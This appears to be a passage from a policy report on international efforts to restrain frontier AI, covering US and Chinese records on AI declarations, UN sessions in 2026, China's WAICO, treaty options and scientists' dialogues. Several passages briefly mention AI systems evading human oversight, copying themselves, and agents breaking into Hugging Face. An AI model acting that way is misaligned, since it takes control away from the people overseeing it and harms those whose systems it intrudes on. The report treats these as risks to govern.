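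Limits on AI are easier to agree on than limits on missiles in one respect. A country that secretly builds extra missiles gains an advantage if nobody finds out, but a country that secretly builds an AI it can't control may be the first to be harmed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that its rivals would gain nothing from the loss of control either. A government that believes this has a reason to obey a limit even when nobody can check whether it does.

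## Could other countries or the UN bring both in?

Other countries might bring the United States and China into shared testing and incident reporting, but they could hardly force either to accept limits on frontier AI. Each can veto any order from the UN Security Council. The countries that make the machines and parts for advanced chips have more power over the two countries than the UN does, but using it would be expensive and none has threatened to.

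### What each country has signed

The table lists the main international texts on AI safety and military AI since 2023. None is legally binding.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| May 2024 | Seoul leaders' declaration and ministers' statement | Signed both | Signed neither |
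| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity | Co-sponsored it | Proposed it |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action" from the military AI summit in Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on military AI | Voted for | Voted for |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
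| February 2026 | Declaration of the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | UN General Assembly vote to appoint the panel's 40 members | Voted against | Voted for |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Signed | Signed |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Did not sign | Did not sign |

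Joe Biden's administration supported every text that came up while it was in office. Under Donald Trump, the United States has signed only the New Delhi declaration, whose signatories made no concrete commitments. It let the General Assembly create the scientific panel, but six months later it called the panel an overreach and voted against the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, while 117 countries voted yes.

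China's record looks more cooperative, but it has mostly supported texts about development and cooperation. Chinese officials went to Seoul in May 2024 but did not join the ministers' statement, which warned that models might evade human oversight or copy themselves. Still, refusing a text doesn't always mean rejecting its content. China stayed out of the blueprint on military AI that September, but two months later Xi Jinping agreed with Biden to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. He may prefer to make such promises directly to Washington.

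The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a binding treaty, but it would not restrain frontier development. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments exempt national security activities. The United States signed it that September but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

### The UN in autumn 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France used its turn as president of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

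The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, told the Council, "The dangers are real and imminent," according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Bengio, Altman and Amodei made modest requests, none of which would slow a company down much. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels to share warnings. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating models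 and verifying compliance. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that Altman and Amodei both told the Council their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, though both companies had released new models in the previous week.

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause and international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, which didn't mention him proposing a limit. Russia's representative wanted people to keep control of AI, but said each state should decide how. Three of the five countries with a veto therefore showed no interest in a Council order to restrain frontier AI.

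Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, asking governments at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

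Neither government has publicly accepted the deadline. In Shenzhen, four days before Guterres spoke, Trump had rejected global regulation. China is closer to Guterres in principle, since Xi's 2023 governance initiative supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. But China has not offered to be bound by one. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to bring the two governments together.

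The UN bodies that he wants governments to use have little power. The scientific panel assesses evidence, and the General Assembly told it not to prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue is a forum for governments and others to talk. Neither covers military AI. The panel can still be useful, because it gives countries without their own AI evaluators a source that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. The panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face as the General Assembly opened.

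### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai. Its members say they want to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

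The WAICO agreement is a treaty, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), so it is more formal than anything in the table. But the published summaries describe no limit on AI, no inspections and no penalties, so a member country can apparently still train any model it likes.

Critics see WAICO as a bid for influence, and Xi's description of it partly supports that view. He called it China's answer to the "call of the Global South", the poorer countries that want access to AI and a say in its rules. If members adopt Chinese technical standards, Chinese models and equipment will be easier for them to buy. China can also point to WAICO when it accuses Washington of forming exclusive clubs.

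WAICO's defenders can reply that poorer countries have good reasons to join. Guterres attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Joining need not mean taking China's side. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised WAICO in July and two months later signed the Call for Control, whose other signatories were mostly American allies. The Straits Times reported that Singapore, which also signed the call, was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc, presumably WAICO.

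A Chinese bid for influence can still produce a useful institution. In 2015 the United States urged its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China had founded. Britain and many others joined anyway, and the bank later financed projects with the World Bank. WAICO could similarly become a place for members to share safety tests. So far it is mainly a development body, and the United States, which has rejected even a UN panel, is very unlikely to join.

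### America's AI exports

The United States is trying to win over many of the same countries by offering them products instead of a treaty. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. One stated aim of the order is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

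In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. These countries are among those that a coalition to restrain AI would most need, but they have already joined an American project to build it faster.

The competition makes restraint harder, because a government that relies on American chips or Chinese models will hesitate to offend its supplier. But Washington could attach safety conditions to what it sells. In the 1950s it offered other countries nuclear technology in return for promises not to make weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of that policy. Buyers of American AI chips could similarly agree to register them and admit inspectors. This would extend verification to data centres outside the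 US and China, though it would not limit anything inside either country.

### A UN treaty

A UN treaty would have the most legitimacy, since every country could help write it. But a treaty binds only the countries that join, and the ones that matter most could stay out. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a discouraging precedent. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

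Governments that want an AI treaty also want different things from it. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and for shared regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries would have basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). One bargain could cover both requests, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. But somebody would have to pay for the chips, and negotiating over them would take time.

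The Security Council could act much faster on misuse. In 2004 its members, including the United States and China, unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which legally requires every state to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to stop people from using AI to make such weapons. It would suit Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, and it resembles the narrow ban that Amodei proposed. Washington might still object to any Council order about AI, and China might worry about its open-weight models. Even so, this is the most plausible binding measure that the UN could produce soon. It would do little about loss of control, because it would not restrict how companies train frontier models.

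### A US–China deal that others join

Only two governments would have to agree at first, and each could protect its main interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began similarly. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries won changes, and the treaty opened for signature the following July.

Trump also prefers bilateral deals to international bodies, but the US and China have so far agreed on little more than talks and warnings. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

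Other countries would have to accept a ceiling quickly, or companies could train their models there. Chinese developers already rent chips in South-East Asia, and American companies are building large data centres in the Gulf. The host governments would want something in return for turning away that business. They might also resent a draft such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, which would give the United States and China control of the system at the start.

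This is still the most promising way to reach a ceiling because it starts with the US and China, whose consent is essential, but it can work only if both countries want one.

### A coalition of other countries

Many governments have already asked for more than Washington or Beijing will accept. On 21 September, the leaders of the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and summon governments when AI reached certain levels of capability. A 21st country had signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

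The Paris Call followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. It began with six governments and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). A day later, the Dutch government listed nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added to France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

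The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published, commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers. But companies have to support outside testing only "where appropriate", and the declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

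That criticism is correct, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not, so a coalition can get promises from American developers without the White House's involvement. Google, Meta and SpaceX did not sign, and the published lists include no Chinese developer.

To get more than promises, the coalition would have to restrict access to its markets or to the goods its factories make. The EU has the best legal tool in its AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order a dangerous model off the European market. In 2025 most of the leading American companies signed the EU's code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the act. No Chinese developers were on the first list of signatories.

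Market rules have gaps, however. A company can keep its strongest model out of Europe and use it at home to build the next one. Europeans can also download a Chinese open-weight model after its developer has left the market. Washington may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

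Other countries have much stronger leverage through the chip supply chain. Chipmaking depends on a few suppliers, such as ASML and TSMC, that are mostly in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and on Japanese companies for essential chemicals and equipment. Together these countries could stop the growth of computing power almost everywhere.

But this leverage would mostly hurt the United States. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, so it has less left to withhold from China. Threatening the United States would mean threatening the country that helps defend all of these places, and Taiwan could hardly risk that. ASML also depends on American parts, so the United States could retaliate. Even under a complete embargo, the roughly 20 million existing frontier AI chips would keep running.

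China can retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. Having backed down over cheap car chips, the Dutch government would struggle to hold out in a dispute over frontier AI.

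The coalition is therefore more likely to succeed by preparing rules than by forcing anyone to accept them. It can develop tests, agree on what counts as a serious incident, and train inspectors whom both powers might accept. This groundwork will then be ready if a disaster changes minds in Washington or Beijing. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so working through it is more likely to win them over than issuing another declaration among allies.

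### Talks among scientists

Scientists can discuss subjects that officials avoid, and nobody treats what they say as a concession. The best-known forum on catastrophic risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other Western and Chinese researchers since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI. They said, for example, that no system should help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

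Six months later, the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI might copy itself and seek power. The red lines may have influenced this warning, given the timing and the fact that Chinese officials listen to scientists such as Yao. But the idea was already common in published research, so the framework's drafters could have found it there, and they turned none of the red lines into a rule.

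Unofficial talks may also have helped produce the 2024 nuclear pledge. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, and its participants discussed keeping AI away from nuclear command years before Biden and Xi did. This probably made the idea familiar in Beijing. But the Biden administration had its own reasons to seek the pledge, and government officials negotiated it.

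Bengio is the clearest case of a scientist moving from unofficial talks into official ones. He now co-chairs the UN panel and has briefed the Security Council, but he has not changed American policy. Kratsios heard his warning on 23 September and still argued against a pause. In China, scientists have helped to get loss of control mentioned in official documents but have not persuaded the government to slow down.
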